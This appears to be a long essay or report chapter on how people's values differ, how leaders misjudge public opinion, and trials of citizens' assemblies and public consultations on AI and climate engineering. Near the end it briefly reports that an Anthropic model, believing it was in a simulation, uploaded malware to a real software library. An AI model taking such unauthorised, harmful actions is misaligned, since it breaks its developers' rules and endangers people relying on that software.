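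They might agree more easily to a rule that bans flights until a study of the drought risk has been published and six months have passed since the decision to fly. The rule would make it harder to act in ignorance or panic, while leaving open whether to cool at all. But governments that expect thousands of deaths next summer would have good reason to object, because the heat could arrive before flights were allowed.

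## Surveys and experiments on how values differ and how people misjudge each other

The aerosol example assumes that its twenty governments disagree. Surveys can test whether real people differ that much, and whether they know what others want. If everyone wanted roughly the same things, it would matter less who ruled. If people's differences were easy to guess, a small group could take everyone's wishes into account without asking.

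### Whether countries are growing apart

Many scholars once expected trade, television and rising incomes to spread the values of Western democracies. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions asked in every round. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how much the averages varied between countries in each round.

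The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and most on questions about personal freedom. It rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% for euthanasia. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On other questions, one country's answers changed and the other's hardly did. Australia's average score for whether divorce is justifiable rose from 0.45 to 0.74, and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15.

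The trend is less dramatic than these examples suggest, and most of the divergence came in the earlier survey rounds. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s.

However, growing richer did not make countries agree. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Neighbouring countries did become more alike. The twenty governments might therefore find allies nearby, but waiting for economic growth probably won't end their dispute.

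### Disagreement inside countries

National averages hide most of the variation between people. Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population, for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). They measured six traits, including patience, altruism and willingness to take risks. To measure patience, interviewers offered a hypothetical choice between money today and a larger sum in a year, then raised or lowered the later sum to find the point at which the person would wait. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers predicted what people did with real money in earlier experiments.

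The average person in one country often differs clearly from the average person in another. But these differences between countries make up only a small part of the variation among individuals:

| Trait | Share of variation between countries | Share if half the measured variation is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 25% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 24% |
| Taking risks | 9.0% | 18% |
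| Trust | 8.2% | 16% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 14% |

The last column adjusts for noise, since people answer the same question differently on different days. Noise makes individuals look more varied than they are but mostly cancels out in a national average, so the true share of variation between countries must be larger than the survey's figure. If half of the measured variation is noise, the share doubles. Falk and colleagues' figures suggest that noise typically makes up 40–50% of the variation in answers to a single question of this kind. Under an assumption they call very conservative, the share between countries would triple, but they are confident that it is not above 50%.

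If 10% of the variation in a trait lies between countries, two people from the same country typically differ about 95% (√0.9) as much as two people picked from anywhere. Even if the share is 25%, they differ about 87% (√0.75) as much. On a council with one seat per country, each seat would therefore represent a population almost as divided as the whole world, at least in these traits. Countries can differ much more on moral questions such as divorce, which this survey didn't ask about.

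### Whom a car should save

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked people what they want from a new technology, which neither survey above did. *The Moral Machine experiment* used an online game about driverless cars. In each scene, a car's brakes have failed and the player chooses which of two groups it kills. The scenes vary in nine ways, including the number of people in each group, their ages, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

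Players most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. The 130 countries compared fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan. A Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries, had a weaker preference for people over pets.

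Countries seem to have differed more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction. Players in nearly all of them favoured saving women, for instance, though by different margins. But the players volunteered, and Awad and colleagues say they probably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. People without computers could easily have different views, which the game wouldn't have recorded.

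The players also disagreed with a German government commission on automated driving, which had said in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* treats such disagreements with rule-makers as more telling than those between countries. It quotes a transport researcher who was troubled that players would save dogs before criminals. Awad and colleagues don't think the public must have the last word, but they warn that a government that gives children no priority will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

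### How much depends on the question

The Moral Machine game did not let players say that a person's age or sex shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave people in Britain and the United States that option. Of those who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women. Of those who could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did, so the first figure does not show that people want cars to favor women.

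But the second figure also depends on wording. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. One could just as accurately have described the third as killing men and women indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray ran a second study with a less flattering description of equal treatment, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though the study also used a different sample, which may account for part of the fall. In that study, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

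After playing the game, 585,531 people used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position meaning not at all. Most still wanted to save the young. The most common answer on gender was that it shouldn't matter. People's choices in the game had favoured high-status characters over low-status ones, but when asked directly, they mostly said that status shouldn't count. The sliders started at positions based on each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left them.

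Even "equal treatment" is ambiguous, as Paulo and Bigman later argued. A self-driving car could treat people equally by ignoring who they are and saving the larger group, or by giving each group the same chance of survival. Someone who ticks "equally" in a survey might strongly object to one of these methods.

People may also want one rule for everybody and another for themselves. Scientific American describes earlier studies in which nearly 2,000 people said that a driverless car should treat its occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. A survey that asked only about the right rule would have missed that preference.

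Wording can change how people answer a survey question, and people in different countries may also understand the same question differently. Researchers have argued about whether this affects the index of "emancipative values", which combines answers on subjects such as divorce, abortion and obedience into a score for how much a person values individual freedom. Boris Sokolov found that the index doesn't measure the same thing on the same scale across the countries in the World Values Survey. If he is right, the same difference in score may not reflect the same difference in values everywhere.

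The political scientist Christian Welzel, who created the index, defended it with colleagues in 2021. They argued that the usual statistical tests fail automatically when countries have very different averages. For example, if nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest possible answer, the tests have hardly any variation to work with. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* answered that statisticians already have methods for such scales, but Welzel and his colleagues stood by their argument in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*. Jackson and Medvedev's main results are less exposed to this dispute because they compare single questions, though a Pakistani and an Australian may still not mean the same thing by "justifiable".

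Some of the measured disagreement may also be about facts. One person might condemn divorce because she believes it harms children, and another might accept it because he believes it doesn't, though both care equally about children. The survey records only their verdicts on divorce. In the Moral Machine, players from countries with weak legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because they are used to people often breaking rules and rarely being punished. Trust, one of the six traits in the preference survey, is also at least partly a belief about how other people behave.

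None of these studies separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about values well enough to measure either. The Moral Machine comes closest because its players know exactly who will die, but real decisions about technology are never that certain. Differences in people's values appear in several surveys with different methods, so we can be fairly confident that they exist, but we should be much less confident about the size of any particular difference.

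### Assuming that others agree

If people differ this much, it matters whether they realise it. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students at Stanford University to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed guessed on average that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused put the figure at 33%. In another study, students imagined that a film crew had recorded them praising a supermarket and wanted to use the film in an advertisement. Those who would allow it guessed that 75.6% of others would too, while those who would refuse put the figure at 57.3%.

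Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect. People can show it even when they believe they are in the minority. The students who refused to appear in the advertisement thought most others would accept, but they expected more people to refuse than the other students did. In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the effect and found it reliable.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this might not be a mistake. Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the board, and so considers every proportion from 0 to 100% equally likely.

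1. If the true proportion is p, the chance that she herself would wear the board is p.
2. When she finds that she would, high values of p become more likely. The weight she should give each value is now proportional to p.
3. Her best estimate is the weighted average of p, which is the integral of p² from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p. This is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.
4. By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should estimate 1/3.

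Two rational students, each using the one person she knows about as evidence, would therefore guess 67% and 33%. Ross and his colleagues recorded guesses very close to these.

Real students know more than this about each other, so they should rely less on their own choice. If two students have seen the same n people choose and then make different choices themselves, their estimates should differ by only 1/(n + 3). With seventeen others, the difference is five percentage points. In Dawes's view, consensus is false only when people give their own choice more weight than someone else's. Evidence on accuracy also supports him. In 1987 Stephen Hoch found that many people guessing others' attitudes would have done better if they had projected more.

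To test whether people rely too heavily on their own choices when guessing what others chose, researchers have to show them some of those other choices. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement did this in 1994 and found that people still relied too heavily on their own answers, even after learning about the bias. But when Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel paid participants for accurate guesses and showed them the choices of several others in a 2000 study, the bias, known as the false consensus effect, disappeared. If anything, people gave their own choice too little weight.

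In a later experiment, published in 2012, Engelmann and Strobel made participants take a small extra step to get the same information, and the effect returned. So people seem able to correct for their own views when the evidence is in front of them and they are paid for accuracy, but many won't look for that evidence. Similarly, many participants in the wiggle-room experiments didn't click a button to find out whom their choice would hurt. Ignorance was convenient for them, though, whereas it lost Engelmann and Strobel's participants money.

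Dawes's argument works only if a person is roughly typical of the people she is guessing about, and someone who has become president or runs an AI company almost certainly isn't. Her friends and colleagues may not be typical either, so asking them could make her more confident without making her more accurate. In their survey, Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree with each other tend to be further from the rest of the world. A leader from such a country will hear much the same opinions at home and may be badly wrong about people elsewhere.

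### Missing agreement that exists

People also make the opposite mistake. In 2024 Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. People guessed too low in every country.

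This can happen alongside the false consensus effect. Suppose the 69% of people who are willing guess 49%, and the 31% who are unwilling guess 30%. The average guess is then about 43%. Both groups guess too low, but willing people still guess higher than unwilling people, which is the false consensus effect. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley (2019) found both effects in the United States and China. Ordinary people, academics and political insiders all underestimated how many others were concerned about the climate, and those who were concerned themselves guessed higher than those who weren't.

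Part of the gap in the 125 countries between the 69% who said they would give money and the average guess of 43% may come from the way people guess. Someone with no idea will often say about half, though that can't explain the whole gap, because the average guess was below half. It is also easier to say you would give money than to give it. If many of the 69% wouldn't give, people who guessed 43% may have been better judges of their neighbours than they appear.

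An experiment in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020 by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, avoids some of this doubt. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of the participants the true figure. About 32% of those men then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

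Those men were already free to sign up, and some did once they knew their neighbours wouldn't disapprove. The twenty governments could be in a similar position with the fund for farmers in poor countries, which is worth joining only if at least ten contribute. If each wrongly believes that the others would refuse, none will propose it. An honest poll might correct that belief, but giving the governments more votes wouldn't.

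### When politicians and experts misjudge the public

Politicians can also misjudge what voters want, even though winning elections depends on knowing it. In surveys from 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American politicians what share of their constituents supported particular policies on issues such as gun control and abortion. They then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians from both parties thought voters were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were furthest off. In an early version of the study, which covered only health care and same-sex marriage, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

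Projection can't be the whole explanation, because if politicians simply assumed that voters agreed with them, Democrats would have overestimated how liberal voters were. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians are misled partly by who contacts them, since Republican citizens had been especially likely to write or call. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) later found that politicians outside the United States also tended to overestimate how conservative voters were, in a study of 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Both studies measure public opinion through surveys, so problems with the surveys could affect their results.

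With AI, many of the important decisions lie with the people who build it. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, published a survey in April 2025 of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through lists of speakers and authors at AI conferences. It had questioned both groups in the second half of 2024:

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
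| More excited than concerned about AI | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The survey shows how wrong experts would be if they projected their own views onto the public. An enthusiastic expert who knew nothing else about public opinion and followed Dawes's rule would guess that two-thirds of the public were more excited than concerned, when the real figure was about one in nine. The survey didn't ask the experts to guess what the public thought, so it doesn't show that they misjudge it.

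The first line of the table is a forecast, and people with the same values can make different forecasts. Experts may know more about what AI can do, or they may be too hopeful about the field they work in. About 63% of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36% of the female experts did. The answer from a panel of experts could therefore depend on who sat on it, as it could with a panel of the public. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2024, and both experts and the public may have changed their minds.

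### Whom people want to decide about AI

In the same Pew survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Majorities also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of the experts).

Pew also asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. If one country held power over advanced AI on everybody's behalf, most of the people it claimed to represent would probably not trust it, which is an objection to such an arrangement even if the country meant well.

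Gallup asked Americans about AI safety rules in 2025, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. The second result shows some support for giving experts a role, but it doesn't show that people want experts to decide whether the world should have these systems.

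The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute has a clear interest in the result, and the 64% combines people who would accept such AI under some conditions with people who never would. The question also didn't specify who would judge whether the proof was good enough. Companies, governments and voters might all claim that right, and people who gave the same answer could disagree about who should have it.

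People may not have settled views on who should decide. In 2023 Pew asked people in 24 countries about systems of government. In the median country, 77% said representative democracy was a good way to govern, 70% approved of citizens voting directly on major issues, and 58% approved of experts making decisions based on what they think is best for the country. Many people evidently approve of two or three of these systems. They may want a mixture, or they may just be agreeing with whatever sounds reasonable. A poll that asks about only one system can therefore find a majority for almost any of them. People might also answer differently after discussing the question with others and hearing from specialists.

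### Whether asking is enough

Those who decide for others therefore have good reason to ask them. Their own values are an unreliable guide to what other people want, and they can miss agreement as well as disagreement. Some people go further and argue that because nobody can speak for everyone, everyone must hold power. That doesn't follow without another premise:

1. People with power often misjudge what others want.
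2. Asking people gives a better idea of what they want than guessing does.
3. People with power will ignore the answers unless others can make them listen.
4. Therefore, others should have some power over the decision.

The surveys and experiments support the first two premises but provide little evidence for the third. A ruler who cared about the public but didn't know what people wanted could commission a good poll and act on it, just as the Saudi men changed their behaviour after hearing a single number. Everyone might be better off even though nobody else had a vote. Evidence for the third premise has to come from elsewhere, such as the Swiss experiment in which leaders took their followers' money after saying that a responsible leader wouldn't.

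Relying on polls also gives a good deal of power to whoever runs them. A government that wanted driverless cars to save women first could have cited the 87.7%, and one that didn't could have cited the 97.9%. A government could also skew a poll on aerosols by asking about deaths from heat but not about drought. People who only answer questions can't add their own, complain about the wording, or stop a government from hiding a result it dislikes. Having an independent body write the questions and publish the answers would solve much of this, and would be far easier than giving every person on Earth a vote.

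But a published poll or drought study can't stop a government that knows what the farmers want and doesn't care. To stop it, the farmers would need a veto, a court or an ally with some power of its own.

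## Trials of public deliberation on technology

Most people who answer a poll on aerosol cooling will have thought about it for a few minutes at most. A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The larger ones are usually called citizens' assemblies and the smaller ones citizens' juries. If farmers who feared a drought sat on one, they could question the climate scientists and complain if nobody had mentioned the monsoon. But they couldn't stop the aerosol flights unless somebody had agreed to act on their recommendations.

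### How a mini-public works

Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the British parliament commissioned, met in 2020 and followed the usual steps:

1. Organisers wrote to 30,000 random households, and 1,748 people volunteered.
2. A computer drew 110 of the volunteers by lot, in a way that made the group resemble the country in age, education, ethnicity and several other respects.
3. Over several weekends, experts and campaigners who disagreed with each other briefed the members and answered their questions.
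4. The members discussed the options in small groups, with facilitators who made sure that quiet people got to speak.
5. They voted by secret ballot, and their recommendations went to parliament in a report.

No one was required to act on the report. *How to Make AI*, by the advocacy group One Project, argues that a citizens' assembly should have the authority to set binding goals, but most assemblies only give advice.

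Choosing members by lottery from volunteers also doesn't give a fully random sample of citizens, because people with free time and an interest in politics are more likely to volunteer. Only about one letter in seventeen produced a volunteer. Organisers can correct for the differences they measure, and here they balanced the group by how worried people were about climate change. This removed one obvious bias, but they couldn't balance the group on everything.

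A small group can also misrepresent the public by chance. Even if 110 people were a perfectly random sample, their vote could easily differ by nine percentage points from what the whole country would decide after the same discussions. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, there is about a one in three chance (0.99¹¹⁰) that none of the 110 belongs to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees AI tools that sort and summarise comments from thousands of people as a way around this limit. But people who respond to a consultation are also volunteers, with no lottery to correct for who chooses to take part, and they don't usually hear from experts or each other.

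### Changed minds and ignored advice

Discussion can change people's minds substantially. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas invited random samples of their customers to spend a weekend discussing where their power should come from. The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the method, surveyed them before and after. Across eight such events, the average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies then invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state began requiring more renewable energy. Texas's strong winds and federal tax credits that made turbines cheaper also contributed to these decisions.

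In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain its decisions, if it couldn't be both. They mostly chose accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations when the system was judging job applicants or offenders. Britain's data protection regulator helped commission the juries and drew on their answers in its guidance for companies.

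In both cases, the people who asked the question wanted to know the answer and could act on it themselves. Mini-publics have had less influence when their advice was unwelcome. Climate Assembly UK voted on several ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which is climate engineering in the broad sense. Almost all members (99%) supported planting and managing forests, but only 42% supported machines that capture the gas directly, and the same share supported burning plants for energy and burying the carbon. The government's 2021 climate strategy relied on both of the less popular methods.

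That may have been the right decision, since the government's own advisers thought Britain would need these methods. Some members worried that stored carbon would leak, which is a factual question that engineers can investigate. Others objected that the methods treat the symptoms and let polluters carry on, which is closer to a disagreement about values. A single vote combines both kinds of objection, so a government can always dismiss the result as a misunderstanding of the engineering.

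The choice of jury members can matter as much as their discussion. In September 2022, 21 people with personal or family experience of serious genetic conditions met near Cambridge to decide whether the British government should ever consider allowing doctors to edit human embryos to prevent such conditions. After four days, a large majority said yes. The all-affected principle supports hearing from them because they had more at stake than most people, but their vote doesn't show what a jury drawn from the whole public would have said. The procedure was still illegal in Britain two years later.

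A leader's promise to act on citizens' proposals may not be enough to ensure that the government adopts them. French President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". In 2020 they asked for a pause in building 5G mobile networks until researchers had studied the effects on health and the environment. Macron compared opponents of 5G to the Amish, and the government auctioned the frequencies that autumn. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

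Ireland left the final decision on abortion to a referendum. A citizens' assembly of 99 people discussed the issue first, and in 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. Parliament held a referendum on the constitutional ban the next year, and 66% voted to remove it. The assembly had been a good guide to public opinion, but the government could have ignored its vote, which it could not do with the referendum.

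Recent assemblies on digital technology have had no such guarantee. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes Canadian assemblies that recommended a regulator and an ombudsperson for digital services. A government bill in 2024 would have created something similar, but it died when the parliamentary session ended. In late 2026, about 150 randomly selected Europeans finished a three-month panel on democracy that also discussed AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would "inform" its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

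### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have run their own consultations and are better placed than most governments to act on the results. A company writes a document describing how its models should behave and trains them to follow it, so it could in principle put the public's answers directly into that document.

#### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick the rules for an AI system's constitution. According to *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They cast about 38,000 votes on some 1,100 statements.

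Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting records, then looks for statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by multiplying, roughly, the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose there are two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a statement, 76% of people agree with it, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports has fewer supporters overall but scores 0.49. Each group therefore has something close to a veto, however small it is.

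The resulting text shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own constitution. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It left out statements that split the groups, such as one placing individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic's staff also merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so the participants didn't make the final decisions even about the text.

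*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on the public's text with one trained on Anthropic's. The first showed less social bias, but the two were about equally capable and their answers reflected similar political views. Either the differences in wording mattered little or the tests were too crude to detect their effects.

Peter and Devlin (2025) point out in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic included only one of the public's principles, on disability, in the constitution for later models. They class the exercise as consultation because the participants gave their views but had no power over the final system.

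#### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, and explained the rankings. An AI system then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

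The AI system had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may be partly a result of that training rather than a sign that the Model Spec reflects their values. OpenAI admits this problem. OpenAI also chose the requests in advance, and a different selection could have produced a different figure.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI systems turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces some of the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults.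 OpenAI rejected tailored political content because it could allow manipulation on a huge scale, and put off allowing erotica until it had better safeguards.

These worries were reasonable, because participants had judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored political message can look harmless on its own but not when somebody sends ten million of them. A mini-public could have heard from experts on manipulation and discussed the danger before voting. OpenAI's participants never had that chance and never saw the final proposals, so we don't know whether they would have agreed with the company.

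#### What followed in 2026

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examines why participants in the same survey preferred some replies to others. Participants had rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could write their own. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no religious commentary and others wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. One version of the data keeps all these conflicts, while the other keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, usually those with the highest ratings. Hitzig and colleagues say this selection often favours the dominant views.

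Even the fuller version requires choices about how to combine answers. To score a reply, it multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants couldn't see each other's suggestions, so only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. If that person gave it a 10, it counted as much as a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2 and 5 × 2 = 10.

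In a follow-up with 982 people, these scores matched the group's average ranking of replies about 75% of the time, but an individual's preferences only a little over 60% of the time. An AI that perfectly followed the group's average preferences would still often disappoint individuals. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a tool for studying disagreement and say it represents the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

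Anthropic rewrote its constitution in a more traditional way, with its own employees as lead authors (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). One of them, Carlsmith, is the philosopher who warned against trusting anyone with too much power. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed the text, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Nobody had chosen these reviewers to speak for the public, though they may well have understood the issues better than 1,000 random Americans.

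An AI may not obey its constitution, whoever writes it. One of Anthropic's models wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and uploaded malware to a real software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute rules. Neerav Kingsland, of the company's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that he couldn't say the model would follow the text every time. A public vote on the wording therefore gives people less control over an AI's behaviour than it appears to.

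### Agreement written by AI

It is hard to write a statement that a divided group will accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could do it. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement through fair discussion. It works in small groups:

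1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting method combines the predictions to pick a winner.
4. Everyone criticises the winning draft, and the system uses the criticisms to write a new one.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, by an average equivalent to about four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

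These effects are modest, and a statement can be popular because it is vague. All twenty governments could probably sign a declaration that any cooling programme should save lives, respect vulnerable countries and proceed with great care, but still disagree about whether to launch the planes on Monday. Anthropic's public constitution has the same problem, since people who agree that an AI should be balanced may have very different ideas of a balanced answer about abortion. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so a group using it could agree on something false.

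One remedy is to produce several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues used AI to write a short list of statements, aiming to give every sufficiently large group of like-minded people one that represents it. If the governments did this, one statement might call for immediate cooling and another for a ban. The list would show what the dispute was about without settling it.

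A more radical idea is to replace the citizens with AI simulations of them. Two contributors to the Canadian essay collection criticise this as a substitute for real participation. A simulation of a farmer might predict her vote fairly accurately, but it can't refuse to cooperate or take the government to court.

### Choosing without knowing one's own position

John Rawls thought that reasonable people would always disagree about the good life. His test for fair rules was that people should choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or unlucky. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this with 2,508 people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*.

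In one experiment, each participant gathered wood in a game with three computer players. Some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. The participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, which could either work mostly in the rich fields, where it would cut the most wood overall, or help the players who had least. Participants who didn't know which field they would get were more likely to choose to help the worst-off than those who did know. They were also more likely to mention fairness in explaining their choice, and to stick to it after learning which field they had, even when changing it would have earned them more. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference.

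This suggests asking people about a technology before they know who will win or lose from it. The twenty governments could agree on compensation for failed rains before any study had shown whose rains would fail. But they already know a good deal about their own climates, and no organiser can make them forget it. The veil in the game also hid only people's positions, not their values. A delegate who thinks that nobody has the right to set the world's temperature will still think so if she doesn't know which country she will live in. In Rawls's thought experiment, the veil hid people's ideas of the good life as well, but a laboratory experiment can't do that.

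### Giving citizens some power

Whoever organises a consultation decides what it is about. Companies ask how their AI should behave, not whether they should build it, which is why the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Obsolete*, calls the Anthropic exercise "market research". Consultations about model behaviour also leave out other important decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets is a matter for legislatures and treaties, and should not depend on the courage of one chief executive.

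*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council with more influence. A hundred randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. The US government would buy AI only from companies that trained models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but they would lose valuable contracts. This would give a mini-public leverage without a new international body. However, a government agency would vet the training materials and the constitutions, and a proposal from the public would need 100,000 signatures. Officials might therefore be able to keep options they disliked from the council, and people outside the United States would have no say.

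In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a country if its rival also slows down and nothing if the rival keeps racing, while racing is worth 3 either way. The country should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will too. Landemore and Tang think trustworthy inspection could provide this confidence, but not if the companies pick the inspectors and write the safety limits.

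An independent assembly might choose fairer limits, but it would still need inspectors with access to data centres in both the United States and China to detect cheating. The argument also depends on both governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If one would rather win, more trust will only make the other easier to exploit.

Getting them to accept the assembly would be difficult too. If it drew 1,000 people by lot from the world's population, only about 40 would be American, and the US government might not want to be bound by what the others decide. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, notes that no global authority could enforce such an assembly's decisions and would rather start locally. Landemore herself worries in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that there may not be enough time for a worldwide process.

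Lack of time is less of a problem if the citizens meet before the emergency. The forum essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do in a crisis and let them act quickly within those limits. In a heatwave, for example, a government might have standing permission to open shelters and move people, but not to launch aerosol flights. Like the waiting period for those flights, the limits may turn out to be wrong when the crisis comes.

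### Letting communities choose separately

All these methods aim at one set of rules, which some critics think is a mistake. Peter and Devlin argue that training a model on the preferences of a small reference group imposes that group's values on every other user. They want communities to shape AI for their own purposes, and to keep their disagreements rather than settle them by vote. One general rule they criticise, from an earlier consultation, is that an AI shouldn't pretend to know the user personally. That is sensible for a chatbot that advises voters, but it would spoil a game in which a character is supposed to be the player's old friend. The British juries valued explanations more in hiring than in medicine, which supports the same point.

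*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. But people have different ideas of a good life, and a company that chose one for its users would be paternalistic. The paper therefore proposes that users and communities decide what their AI should help them achieve, with many centres of oversight instead of one.

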